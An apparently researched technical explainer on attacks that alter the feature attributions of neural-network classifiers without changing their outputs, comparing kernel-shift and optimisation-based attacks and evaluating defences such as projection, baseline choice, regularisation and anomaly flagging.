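Ordinary data preparation also introduces constant shifts. Many image programs subtract an average brightness from every pixel before the first layer. If that average is 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, the zero vector in the network's coordinates represents a dark grey image. A black image has the value −0.13 in every pixel, or −0.13 divided by the scaling factor if the program also rescales. Two auditors could both report a "zero baseline" and get different scores from the same network, so a record of the test should give the baseline in the original units.

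## Reading the experiments and comparing with optimisation-based attacks

The formulas predict how a kernel shift changes the scores, but not how badly such shifts distort the explanations of trained networks. The evidence on that question comes from the 2025 paper by Simpson and colleagues. Their 2024 paper is purely theoretical, and they still left experiments to future work when they revised it in February 2025.

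### What the 2025 experiments tested

Simpson and colleagues trained a two-layer dense network on each of three datasets and explained its predictions before and after an attack.

| Dataset | Input features | First-layer neurons | Test accuracy | Example shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits | 784 | 16 | 96.1% | A picture of a 5 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 30 | 16 | 96.8% | One malignant record |
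| Mobile network traffic | 20 | 8 | 97.3% | One Android flow |

Training accuracy was 98.3%, 96.9% and 97.2% respectively, so the networks had learned their tasks without much overfitting. The traffic data come from two 40-hour recordings of three Android and two iOS devices. The network identifies the operating system from 20 numerical features of each flow, and the researchers left out 16 categorical features.

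To attack the 5, they try to build a kernel vector that looks like a 3. They number the basis vectors of the kernel k¹, k² and so on, multiply kⁱ by the brightness of pixel i in a picture of a 3, and sum the results over a chosen set of pixels. They then scale the sum by δ and add it to the 5. They suggest the same construction for the other two datasets, with a subset of the features in place of the pixels.

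Whether the sum looks like a 3 depends on the basis. The singular value decomposition gives basis vectors that aren't tied to individual pixels, so the sum would generally look like noise. Row reduction gives a basis in which each vector is 1 at its own pixel and 0 elsewhere, except at 16 shared pixels. A sum of these vectors can match the 3 everywhere outside those 16 pixels. A more reliable method, which is not in the paper, is to project the picture y of the 3 onto the kernel, which gives KKᵀy, the kernel vector closest to y.

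The size limit for the digits, ε = 1, lets a shift turn a black pixel white, so the added 3 could be as visible as the original 5. The paper's heatmaps show the explanation for increasing values of δ, and Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that changing the explanation more requires changing the input more.

In the traffic example, the largest change to any feature was also 1. The paper doesn't give the size of the change in the breast cancer example or explain how the researchers scaled the tabular features. In the original units of the breast cancer data, a change of 1 would be trivial for the mean area, which is typically in the hundreds, but impossible for the mean smoothness, which is about 0.1. If they standardised the features, a change of 1 is one standard deviation.

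The experiments use IG and SHAP to compute explanations. SHAP scores a feature by the average effect on the output of adding it to different combinations of the other features. The account of the experiments doesn't give the baseline for IG, the version of SHAP or its background data. This makes the results hard to reproduce, because a kernel shift can change IG at one baseline and leave it unchanged at another.

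The paper shows the changes in the explanations only as heatmaps and bar charts. Simpson and colleagues call the new explanations for the cancer record and the traffic flow "orthogonal" to the old ones, but they report no angle, correlation or other measure of the difference.

In the example network, making the scores exactly orthogonal to the original ones requires a large shift. With a zero baseline, the original scores are (1, 2, 1), and the shifted scores are orthogonal to them only at s = 3, where the input is (4, −2, 4) and the scores are (4, −4, 4).

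The experiments show that the attack can visibly change an explanation of a trained network when the shift is large. They use only one example per dataset, so they can't show how often the attack works or how small the shift can be. The paper also claims that two other attribution methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, are vulnerable, but the experiments don't include them.

### Checks for a reported attack

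A reader can apply the following checks to any claim that an input change altered an explanation without altering the prediction.

1. **Is the output equal to numerical precision?** An unchanged class is not enough, since its score could still fall a long way. For the digit, Simpson and colleagues report only that the class stayed the same. Measuring the difference in output would have confirmed that the code was correct.
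2. **If the baseline is random, is there a repeat-run control?** SHAP software that samples combinations of features or background examples needs this control too. The 2025 paper reports none.
3. **Did anyone try a random shift of the same size?** If random changes disturb the explanation just as much, the attack adds little beyond keeping the output fixed. The 2025 paper has no such comparison.
4. **Did the ranking change, or only the values?** The breast cancer chart does show a change of ranking, but the paper gives no rank correlation or count of how many leading features changed.
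5. **Did every input stay in its valid range?** The procedure in the 2025 paper limits only the size of the shift, which is not enough.

The example network shows why the third check matters. Moving each feature of (1, 1, 1) up or down by 0.5 gives eight possible shifts. With a zero baseline, the middle feature keeps the highest score in five of them and ties for it in two. It loses the highest score only under the kernel shift (0.5, −0.5, 0.5). A random shift of this size would therefore rarely reverse the ranking, so the direction of the shift matters.

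The digit network could be different because its kernel covers about 98% of the input dimensions, so random noise is almost entirely a kernel shift. A random kernel shift would change the scores by about as much as ordinary noise of the same length, unless the small part of the noise outside the kernel had a large effect on the gradient. Without a control, readers can't tell whether the heatmap changed because of the 3-shaped pattern or because changes of up to 1 per pixel would disturb any heatmap.

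Whether a change looks serious can also depend on the measure. When the example's scores go from (1, 2, 1) to (1.5, 1, 1.5), their cosine similarity is 0.87, so the change looks small. But their rank correlation is −1, because the feature that ranked highest now ranks lowest.

The rank correlation between attributions before and after an attack can also be compared with the rank correlation between different attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. An attack that lowers the correlation to 0.6 may therefore change the ranking less than switching to another method would.

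### Attacks that search for the change

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou published an early attack on explanations in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2019). As Simpson and colleagues describe it, the attack moves the input step by step in the direction that changes the explanation fastest, while keeping the predicted class the same and limiting how far the input moves. It needs no kernel, so it can work on a network whose first layer has full rank.

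Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe the earlier results as untargeted, meaning that the explanation changes but not towards a chosen picture. Their own attack tries to reproduce a target explanation hᵗ. If h(x) is the explanation and g(x) is the list of class outputs, they use gradient descent to find a changed input x̃ that minimises

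‖h(x̃) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖².

The first term moves the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs close to the originals. The constant γ sets the balance between the two. After every step, the attack puts the pixels back into their valid range.

Changing a gradient-based explanation by gradient descent requires the network's second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search, and then test the finished image on the original network.

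They attacked 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods, including IG, with a few thousand steps per image. The network was VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and each target was the explanation of another photograph. In one example, they changed a picture of a dog so that its explanation looked like the explanation of a cat picture.

The predicted class stayed the same for every image. For all six methods, the median change in the output vector was of the order of 0.001. By three similarity measures, the new explanations closely resembled their targets and the images had hardly changed. The researchers report similar results on three other network designs and on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset.

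This is much broader evidence than three examples, and the attack achieves more because it can target almost any heatmap. However, it keeps the output only approximately fixed. The similarity measures also compare whole maps, so they don't directly show how many of the highest-scoring pixels changed.

### Why a small change can have a large effect

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the success of their attack by curvature. All the inputs that give the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always at right angles to this surface. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it can turn the gradient through a large angle without changing the output.

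The following function, which is not from their paper, makes this visible:

F(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(100(x₁ − x₂)).

The last term never changes the output by more than 0.01, but it strongly affects the gradient, which is (1 + c, 1 − c) with c = cos(100(x₁ − x₂)). At (1, 1) the output is 2 and the gradient is (2, 0). If we add π/200 (about 0.016) to the first feature and subtract it from the second, the output is still 2, but the gradient becomes (0, 2). A plain gradient explanation now gives all the credit to the second feature instead of the first.

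IG with a zero baseline changes less because it averages the gradient along the path. Its scores still go from (2, 0) to about (1.02, 0.98), which is a large effect for such a small change. The function has no kernel shifts because its first layer computes both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which together determine the input.

For the first feature, moving the input contributes about 0.03 to the change in IG and the new average gradient contributes about −1.02, so nearly all of the change comes from the gradient. With a kernel shift, the average gradient stays the same, and the change in IG is proportional to the size of the shift.

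Dombrowski and colleagues also prove a bound for networks with softplus activations. Let n(p) be the gradient at p, rescaled to length 1. For two nearby points p and q on the same surface of constant output,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| d ≤ βCd.

Here d is the distance between the points measured along the surface, and λ is the surface's largest curvature in the neighbourhood. The parameter β sets how sharply softplus bends, and C depends on the weights. The bound holds only if the gradient's length stays above some positive number. Two inputs can be close in a straight line but far apart along a winding surface, so even modest curvature can allow a large change in the explanation. The bound also suggests lowering β as a defence, since this limits how far the gradient can turn.

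The gradient stays the same along every kernel direction, so curvature plays no part in a kernel shift, and the shift can't change a plain gradient explanation. In the example network, the gradient is (2, 4, 2) at both (1, 1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5, 1.5), although the IG scores differ.

This contradicts the SmoothGrad theorem (Theorem 5.11) in the 2025 paper by Simpson and colleagues. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, x + aᵢ. If u is in the kernel, the gradient at x + u + aᵢ equals the gradient at x + aᵢ, so the average is the same for the same noise. With new noise, any difference is sampling error. According to the theorem, every member of their symmetry group except the identity gives an attack, but each of them adds a kernel vector to the input, so none of them is an attack. The paper's corresponding claim for LIME fails too, because it relies on a continuous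 version of LIME that is equivalent to SmoothGrad.

Of the six methods that Dombrowski and colleagues attacked, a kernel shift can affect only those that use the input values directly:

- Gradient × input changes by u ⊙ ∇F(x), and IG with a fixed baseline changes by u ⊙ G.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, can also change. With their first-layer rule, the change in score i is uᵢ times a factor that the shift doesn't affect, so it is again proportional to the shift.
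- The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution depend on the input only through the first-layer sums, so their scores stay the same.

A proportional effect can still be substantial when an image has many pixels. Suppose 100 of 784 pixels are white, the rest are black, the baseline is black and all the average slopes have the same size. The absolute changes from a kernel shift of 0.05 at every pixel would add up to 39% of the total original score (784 × 0.05 = 39.2, against 100), assuming the software accepts pixels slightly outside the valid range.

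The two kinds of attack also reveal different things about the network. Baniecki and Biecek, in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, trace the fragility of image explanations to the network itself. That fits the sine example, where a tiny step sharply changes how the network responds to each feature. But a kernel shift leaves every neuron's behaviour unchanged, so their explanation doesn't apply. The attributions change only because IG multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline.

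An attacker with access to the weights can combine the two methods. Once a search has found an input with a different gradient, adding a kernel shift changes the scores further without changing the output at all.

### Tracing an attack to its cause

Simpson and colleagues see traceability as the main advantage of their approach. They argue that with an optimisation-based attack "one cannot trace how an adversarial point was generated", because only the final point is available.

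A kernel shift is unusually easy to explain. An auditor who has both inputs can check that W(x̃ − x) = 0, which proves that the output had to stay the same, and can then calculate the change in every score. The auditor doesn't need to know how the attacker chose the shift.

But the changed input alone doesn't reveal the original. In the example network, (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) could have come from (1, 1, 1), (0, 2, 0) or any other input on the same kernel line. Nothing inside the network distinguishes these inputs, so an auditor would need the original record or some knowledge of what realistic inputs look like.

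The claim about optimisation is also too strong. An attacker can record every step of a search, and anyone with the same network, starting image and settings can repeat it. With both inputs, an auditor can split the change in IG into its two parts, as in the sine example, and see how much comes from the gradient. This identifies the cause of the change, although it doesn't provide a short formula for the attack.

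### Attack studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent attacks often require less access to the network. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) introduced AttaXAI, an evolutionary search that tests random changes on the model and adjusts its sampling distribution towards those that work best. In *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* (2025), Williams, Schrouff and Goetz replaced separate changes to each pixel with semi-transparent coloured circles. This makes the search more efficient because a few circles have far fewer settings to tune than thousands of pixels. They report that their attack outperformed earlier methods on medical and natural images, and they designed it to work on coarse explanations as well as detailed ones.

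An attack without access to the model's weights doesn't necessarily need a search. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) uses only the model's predictions and explanations. It finds the second most likely class for an image and chooses another image that the model confidently assigns to that class. It then blends the second image's highest-scoring pixels into the first with a weight of 3% to 15%.

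The experiments tested saliency maps, IG and DeepLIFT SHAP on two ImageNet classifiers and compared the attack with Gaussian noise. At the same strength setting, the attack changed the explanations much more than the noise did, particularly for the vision transformer. However, the attacked images were also slightly less similar to the originals than the noisy ones were, so the difference may be partly due to the size of the change rather than the choice of pixels.

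Unlike a kernel shift, the method keeps the outputs only approximately the same and has no formula that predicts the new scores. But it also works in a single step, so kernel shifts are not the only way to avoid a search.

Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, used an optimisation-based attack on detectors of computer-generated music. They tested it on 100 randomly chosen recordings and three networks: VGGish, which is convolutional, and AST and SpecTTTra, which use attention. The explanations came from LRP and Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using gradients in a late layer. The music should mask changes below a certain loudness threshold, and the attack penalises changes above it.

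They compared the new attack with two others, including projected gradient descent (PGD), which limits only the numerical size of the change. On PESQ, a sound-quality scale that goes up to 4.5, the new attack's median score was between 3.77 and 4.43, depending on the network, while PGD's was between 2.76 and 2.84. A numerical limit is therefore a poor guide to what a listener would notice, and the same caution applies to ε in the kernel-shift experiments.

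Kitłowski and colleagues combine two measures of change, cosine similarity and the overlap between the top-scoring regions. They multiply the result by sound quality and set it to zero if the predicted class changes. They then rank the nine pairs of network and attack, with lower ranks meaning greater vulnerability. SpecTTTra was the hardest to attack, with a mean rank of 7.83, compared with 4.17 for VGGish and 3.00 for AST.

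The differences between the attacks are less certain. The mean ranks were 4.17 for the new attack, 5.00 for PGD and 5.83 for the third, with standard deviations of 1.28, 0.68 and 1.28. The score includes sound quality, so it also favours an attack designed to preserve sound quality. The study reports ranks but no typical values for the overlap, so readers can't tell how many of the leading regions changed. It also has no random-noise control.

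A kernel shift would not affect Grad-CAM in a late layer, because that layer's activations and gradients would stay exactly the same. The audio results therefore show that explanations can be fragile for reasons that a search for the kernel would miss.

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measure how far five attacks shift the SHAP scores of random forests and XGBoost models trained on four cybersecurity datasets. These models combine decision trees and have no first-layer weight matrix, so the kernel test doesn't apply to them. The study also doesn't hold the predictions fixed, and the attacks can degrade them, so a shift in the scores alone is not evidence that the explanation failed.

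Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, ask how many changes an attacker needs to expose a given amount of instability. An explanation method that requires more changes is more stable. Counting changes gives a better comparison than recording whether an attack succeeded, but a weak search can overestimate the number needed and make the explanation look safer than it is. For kernel shifts, the auditor can avoid this problem by calculating the shortest shift that makes two features tie.

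None of these studies tests the construction by Simpson and colleagues. Title searches found no independent replication or published critique of either of their papers, though a search through citing papers might find one. A replication would take little work because the digit and breast cancer datasets are public, the networks are small, and one singular value decomposition gives the whole kernel. The most useful replication would compute attributions for every test input with a stated baseline, use shifts much smaller than 1, and run an optimisation-based attack on the same networks with the same size limits.

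## Deciding whether the changed explanation is wrong, and what to do about it

A replication could measure how much the explanations change, but it couldn't show whether the new ones are wrong. That depends on whether an explanation should describe how the network works or how the values in one input led to its output. In the example network, the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) both give 4. With a zero baseline, IG gives scores of (1, 2, 1) for the first and (1.5, 1, 1.5) for the second.

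### The case that the explanation was fooled

Both inputs give the first-layer sums 2 and 2, and the rest of the network's computation depends only on those sums. An explanation of the network's reasoning should therefore be the same for both. A reader who is told that the middle feature matters most for one input and least for the other would wrongly conclude that the network treats them differently.

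Small changes to the features support this view. At either input, adding 0.01 to the middle feature raises the output to 4.0401, while adding it to the first or third raises the output to 4.02. The middle feature has about twice the effect of either neighbour, yet IG ranks it last at the input (1.5, 0.5, 1.5).

Simpson and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that a changed explanation is wrong. Their definition counts any change in the scores as a successful attack, and they describe attacks on explanations as producing "orthogonal reasoning used by the neural network". But a kernel shift does not change the network's reasoning.

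### The case that nothing went wrong

Integrated gradients explains the difference between an input and a baseline, and the two inputs differ from the zero baseline in different ways. We can check this without any attribution method by setting one feature to zero in each input and measuring how far the output falls.

| Feature set to zero | Fall in output from (1, 1, 1) | Fall in output from (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) |
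|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 |
| Middle | 3 | 1.75 |
| Third | 2 | 3 |

The ranking reverses here too, so the reversal in the IG scores reflects a real difference between the inputs.

IG also satisfies completeness and symmetry preservation at both inputs, since Lerma and Lucas prove these properties for IG and they apply to each input separately. A kernel shift that moves a feature 5% farther from a fixed baseline makes its score 5% larger in magnitude, so the change is proportionate.

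### Three requirements that no attribution can meet together

The disagreement can't be resolved by finding a better formula. Suppose we want an attribution with a fixed zero baseline to meet three requirements:

- The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- A feature that equals its baseline value scores zero.
- Inputs that differ by a kernel shift get the same scores.

In the example network, (0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2) differ by a kernel shift, and the network outputs 4 for both. At (0, 2, 0), the first two requirements force the scores to be (0, 4, 0). At (2, 0, 2), the middle feature equals its baseline value, so its score must be 0, and the two inputs can't have the same scores.

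This argument applies to every attribution method. It means that any safeguard that makes the feature scores stable must either violate one of the other requirements or change the baseline. The argument does not appear in either attack paper by Simpson and colleagues.

### How the purpose decides

An auditor who asks whether a loan model relies on gender is asking about the model, so the answer shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent applications the auditor explains. For this purpose, the change in the IG scores is a defect.

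A doctor who asks which measurements distinguish a patient from a reference patient wants an answer about that patient, so different measurements should lead to a different answer. If someone has tampered with the record, IG correctly explains a false record, and the remedy is to check the record against its source.

People often use one explanation for both purposes. The doctor may also use the highlighted measurements to judge whether the network bases its diagnosis on medically sensible features, which is a question about the model.

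With a fixed baseline, a simple option is to show IG's two factors, the distance from the baseline and the average gradient G, separately. For (1, 1, 1), the distances are (1, 1, 1) and G is (1, 2, 1). For (1.5, 0.5, 1.5), the distances are (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) and G is still (1, 2, 1), so the reader can see that the input changed but the network's average response did not. This requires a second heatmap, and G on its own can highlight empty background where the network would respond if something were there.

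### Projecting the input onto the row space

If the explanation has to be a single stable list, the software can remove the input's kernel component before it computes IG. That leaves the row-space part, x − KKᵀx. In the example, every input equivalent to (1, 1, 1) becomes (2/3, 4/3, 2/3), and the scores are always

(2/3, 8/3, 2/3).

After projection, the scores still add up to 4, but they are no longer the scores of the original input. At (0, 2, 0), only the middle feature differs from the baseline, so plain IG gives it all the credit. After projection, the middle feature keeps two thirds of the credit, and the other two features share the rest even though both are zero in the original input.

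Projection gives all equivalent inputs the same scores, but those scores depend on how the features are scaled. Suppose we measure the middle feature in units a tenth the size, so that (1, 1, 1) becomes (1, 10, 1), and adjust the weights to match. The kernel direction is now (1, −10, 1), and the projection is about (1.96, 0.39, 1.96). The scores become about (1.96, 0.08, 1.96), so the middle feature falls from first place to last. Plain IG gives (1, 2, 1) in either set of units.

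The training data offer a less arbitrary choice. If m is their mean and Σ their covariance matrix, the software can replace x by

x̂ = m + ΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁻¹W(x − m).

If the data follow a normal distribution, this is the most probable input with the same first-layer sums as x, so it also has the same output. It doesn't depend on the units. The formula requires WΣWᵀ to be invertible. The explanation is still for a substitute record, which may have values outside the valid range.

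If the baseline isn't zero, the auditor should replace it in the same way as the input. Otherwise an input that equals its baseline can get nonzero scores, even though there is no difference to explain. For example, if both are (1, 0, 0), projecting only the input gives scores of (0, 1/3, −1/3).

### Letting the baseline move with the input

Shifting the baseline by the same kernel vector as the input also keeps the scores stable. One such baseline is the input's kernel component, which is (1/3, −1/3, 1/3) for (1, 1, 1) and (5/6, −5/6, 5/6) for (1.5, 0.5, 1.5). The displacement from baseline to input is (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) in both cases, so the scores are the same as with projection. This version explains the original input, but each input has its own reference point, so two patients' scores are hard to compare.

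Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal, so that the attributions reflect only the input. An input's kernel component gives the same output as the zero baseline, so it meets the output condition whenever the zero baseline does. But it can contain most of the image. In the digit network, the kernel is so large that the kernel component of a 5 may look much like the 5.

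Adding Gaussian noise to the input gives another moving baseline. In the example network, if the noise in each feature has standard deviation 0.5, the output at the baseline is on average 0.25 higher than at the input, so the scores add up to −0.25 on average. They explain why the output at the input differs from the output at noisy copies of it, not why the output is 4 and not 0.

### Explaining hidden activations instead

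A kernel shift doesn't change any hidden neuron's activation, so attributions to these neurons also stay the same if the baseline is fixed. In the example network, the output is s₁s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the two first-layer sums. With a zero baseline, each sum gets an attribution of 2 at both inputs.

*Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the general formula for applying IG to hidden neurons. As the input moves along the path from the baseline, the hidden activations also trace a path. Each neuron's share of the change in output is the sum, along that path, of the output's gradient with respect to the neuron's activation times the change in that activation. Simpson and colleagues use the same idea under the name neural conductance.

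The drawback is that neurons have no names a doctor would recognise. An auditor can show which measurements enter each sum, but dividing a neuron's score among those measurements brings back the original problem. The division of credit for x₁ + x₂ has to depend on the separate values of x₁ and x₂, which the network never uses within that sum.

The next layer can also have a kernel. Simpson and colleagues propose attacking neural conductance by applying their construction to the part of the network after the hidden layer. If 16 hidden neurons feed 10 output neurons, at least six independent changes to the hidden activations leave the outputs unchanged. To use one, the attacker must find an input that produces the altered activations. Such an input may not exist, because ReLU activations can't be negative. The change also alters the hidden neurons' activations, so a changed explanation would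 be easier to defend.

### Reporting the range over equivalent inputs

Software can compute the lowest and highest score each feature gets among all inputs with the same first-layer sums. If the features in the example must stay between 0 and 2, the inputs equivalent to (1, 1, 1) range from (0, 2, 0) to (2, 0, 2). The middle feature's score can then be anywhere from 0 to 4, and the others' scores can be anywhere from 0 to 2. If each feature can change by at most 0.1, the middle feature always has the highest score, because its score is at least 1.8 and the others' scores are at most 1.1.

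The linear programs that find the largest change in each score give these ranges directly. An auditor can also minimise the gap between two scores over all equivalent inputs to check whether one feature always outranks the other. This tests a ranking better than comparing the scores' separate ranges, which may overlap even if the order never changes.

The ranges can be too wide to be useful. With a black baseline and pixels between 0 and 1, the score of pixel i at any valid input lies between 0 and Gᵢ. If a network ignores 98% of the input dimensions, the scores of many pixels may span that whole interval, and the report then adds little to a map of G. Many of the equivalent images would also be meaningless noise, so the auditor needs to decide which ones are realistic enough to include.

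### Flagging unusual kernel components

An auditor can monitor for suspicious inputs without changing the attribution. The auditor computes the kernel components of the training data, records how they vary, and flags new inputs whose components fall far outside the usual pattern. This doesn't require the original version of an altered input.

Suppose the kernel component of the example's training data is a(1, −1, 1), where a has mean 1/3 and standard deviation 0.1. The input (1, 1, 1) has a = 1/3, which is the mean. At (1.5, 0.5, 1.5), a is 5/6, which is five standard deviations above the mean. A shift with s = 0.1 raises a by only one standard deviation and would pass.

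When the kernel is large, checking the kernel component's overall length detects only large shifts. Suppose the kernel has 768 independent dimensions, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The squared length then averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. A shift in a random direction needs a length of about 11, or about 0.4 standard deviations in each dimension, to raise the squared length three standard deviations above average. Smaller shifts can still change many pixels. Predicting the kernel component from the row-space component and checking for a mismatch would catch more of them, because the two components are usually related in real data.

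Some legitimate inputs will trigger the alarm, such as records of patients with rare conditions. An attacker who knows the training data can avoid triggering it by choosing a shift that looks typical. If kernel components vary widely among ordinary records, a shift won't stand out, because normal use already includes equivalent inputs with different explanations.

### Using a first layer without a kernel

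A first layer of full rank rules out exact kernel shifts. For 28 × 28 images, a dense layer needs at least 784 neurons to achieve this, and so at least 614,656 weights, compared with 12,544 in the 16-neuron digit network. Near-symmetries can remain, so the auditor should still check the smallest singular values.

A network can have an input symmetry even when its first layer's singular values are all large. In the example, we could add a third neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃. The first layer would then have full rank, but if the rest of the network did not use the new neuron, every kernel shift of the old layer would still leave the output and the average gradient unchanged. The test should therefore measure how the whole network responds to these shifts.

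No design removes every pair of equivalent inputs, because a continuous function from 784 numbers to 10 must give some different images the same ten class scores. A useful classifier also has to ignore some differences between images. Removing the kernel makes equivalent pairs harder to find and removes the guarantee that a single shift leaves the output unchanged for every input.

### Why defences against curvature leave the kernel in place

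Much of the work on robust explanations tries to stop the gradient from changing sharply between nearby inputs. Smoother activation functions do this by changing the part of the network after the first weighted sums, so W and its kernel stay the same. Smoothing can make the scores larger or smaller, but with a fixed baseline, a kernel shift still changes each score by the same percentage as before, because the gradient cancels out of that percentage.

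Chen and colleagues instead add a penalty during training. For each training example x, they look for a nearby input x̃ that makes the following quantity as large as possible, then train the network to reduce it:

loss(x) + λ · size(IG from x to x̃).

Here IG attributes the change in the loss, with x as the starting point, and λ is the penalty's weight. If x̃ = x + u is a kernel shift, the gradient is constant along the path, so the attribution is u ⊙ ∇loss(x). Its entries sum to zero because the shift doesn't change the loss.

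The penalty's effect on kernel shifts therefore depends on how it measures size. A plain sum is zero for these shifts, so it doesn't penalize them. Chen and colleagues warn in general terms that large changes in attribution can cancel in a sum. If the penalty uses attributions to hidden neurons, every entry is zero. Only a measure such as the sum of absolute values, applied to the input features, pushes training to reduce the effect of kernel shifts, by making the gradients smaller. Even then, a confident network's loss can have a tiny gradient while the class score that users want explained has a large one.

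For one-layer networks, with absolute values and a limit of ε on the change to each feature, their objective becomes the classic soft-margin one, which requires the classifier to be right by a margin of ε‖w‖₁, where w is the weight vector. They conclude that this training makes both predictions and interpretations robust. Yet a single neuron with n inputs and nonzero weights has a kernel of n − 1 dimensions however it is trained. Smaller weights limit the absolute change in each score, but the ranking can still reverse.

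The method helps protect explanations against attacks that try to change them. When the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues was run on one photograph of a windflower, only 0.1% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for an ordinary network, compared with 58.8% and 60.1% for two versions of the new training. Chen and colleagues also report better robustness on four image datasets, although the penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss when training stopped.

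*Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) measures the dissimilarity between the attributions of x and x + δ, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. For a kernel shift, this means comparing IG with IG + u ⊙ G. If the comparison uses rank correlation, shrinking every entry of G by the same factor has no effect, so training would have to change the relative sizes of the slopes or W to reduce the dissimilarity.

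More recent work has reduced the computation that curvature defences need. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) compares penalising curvature directly with reducing it indirectly. On Imagenette, a small set of photographs, the indirect method gave similar robustness with about a quarter of the training computation. The networks included ViT-B/16, a base-size vision transformer. The pretrained base transformer that Liu and colleagues examined has almost no kernel, so we would learn little from robustness measured on such a network about kernel shifts on a network with a narrow first layer.

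### Keeping explanations close to the data

Real images and records occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Researchers often model this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. The tangent space at a point contains the directions in which a small step stays close to the surface.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, attack explanations by changing the model and keeping the input fixed. They prove that another model can give the same output everywhere on the surface where the data lie, while its explanation closely matches almost any target. With a suitable scaling, the mean squared error between the explanation and the target is at most d/D, where d is the dimension of the surface and D that of the input. This is possible because training determines the model's output on the data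 but not its slopes in directions that leave the surface.

Their loan example uses three features: gender, income and taxes, with taxes always equal to 0.4 times income. The original weights are (0.9, 0.1, 0), so the model relies mainly on gender. Adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the model doesn't change its output for real applicants, but the weights become (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Gender now appears to be the least important feature.

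Anders and colleagues defend against this by projecting the explanation onto the tangent space. In the loan example, that removes the part of the gradient along (0, 0.4, −1) and leaves about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03) for both models, so the reliance on gender is visible again. They report that the projected explanations were also much more robust in their experiments.

Anders and colleagues exploit directions in which the data don't vary, whereas a kernel shift uses directions to which the network doesn't respond. Their defence only partly helps with kernel shifts. Suppose all the training data in the example satisfy x₁ − x₂ + x₃ = 1, so a kernel shift always moves an input off the plane containing the data. Projecting the IG scores onto the tangent space gives (1, 2, 1) at (1, 1, 1) and (5/6, 5/3, 5/6) at (1.5, 0.5, 1.5). The middle feature again has the highest score, but the total drops from 4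 to 10/3.

At (2, 1, 0), which also fits the data, the same shift changes the projected scores from about (1.33, 1.67, 0.33) to (0.92, 1.33, 0.42), so their proportions change as well. Projection doesn't cancel the effect because the entrywise product of u and G usually has a component in the tangent space. If the data do vary along the kernel, the projection may remove even less.

Some evidence also suggests that people find explanations in the tangent space clearer. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023) estimated the tangent space with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. They found that attributions closer to the tangent space tended to match human perception better on digits, photographs and medical images. In a user study, described in the earlier version *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based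 Explanations* (2022), participants chose between pairs of images without knowing that these were explanations. But a clear explanation may not be faithful to the network. If the network relies on a pattern outside the tangent space, projection hides a fault that an auditor would want to find.

### Choosing the baseline to fit the data

Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, keep the IG formula but choose a separate baseline for each input. They use gradient descent to find a baseline that makes the part of the explanation outside the tangent space small, and they measure the share of the explanation's squared length that lies inside it. On three example images, this share exceeded 0.91, compared with 0.06 to 0.24 for a zero baseline. They tested the method on four image datasets, using an autoencoder to estimate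 the tangent space, but not against any attack.

Simpson and colleagues' method could resist kernel shifts if the autoencoder gives the same tangent space for x and x + u and the baseline can be any point. Every explanation available for x would then also be available for x + u, because the baseline can shift by u too. A baseline search that starts from the input plus fixed noise would take the same steps in both cases and end with the same scores, but one that starts from a black image might not. But Simpson and colleagues define the baseline as a point on the data manifold, which could rule out the shifted baseline.

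An auditor should watch for a flaw in the objective. It minimises the length of the part of the explanation outside the tangent space, which is zero whenever the whole explanation is zero. In the example network, the baseline (−1, −1, −1) gives an explanation of all zeros for the input (1, 1, 1). Baselines very close to the input also make every score tiny. Simpson and colleagues exclude only the input itself as a baseline, so the software should also require the outputs at the input and the baseline to differ substantially.

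Their comparison with chance also needs correcting. They give a random vector's expected share as about √(n/d), where n is the dimension of the tangent space and d is that of the input. Because they square the lengths, the expected share is n/d. For CIFAR-10, with n = 144 and d = 3,072, this lowers the threshold from 0.22 to 0.047. An explanation that falls below their threshold may therefore still be better aligned than a random vector.

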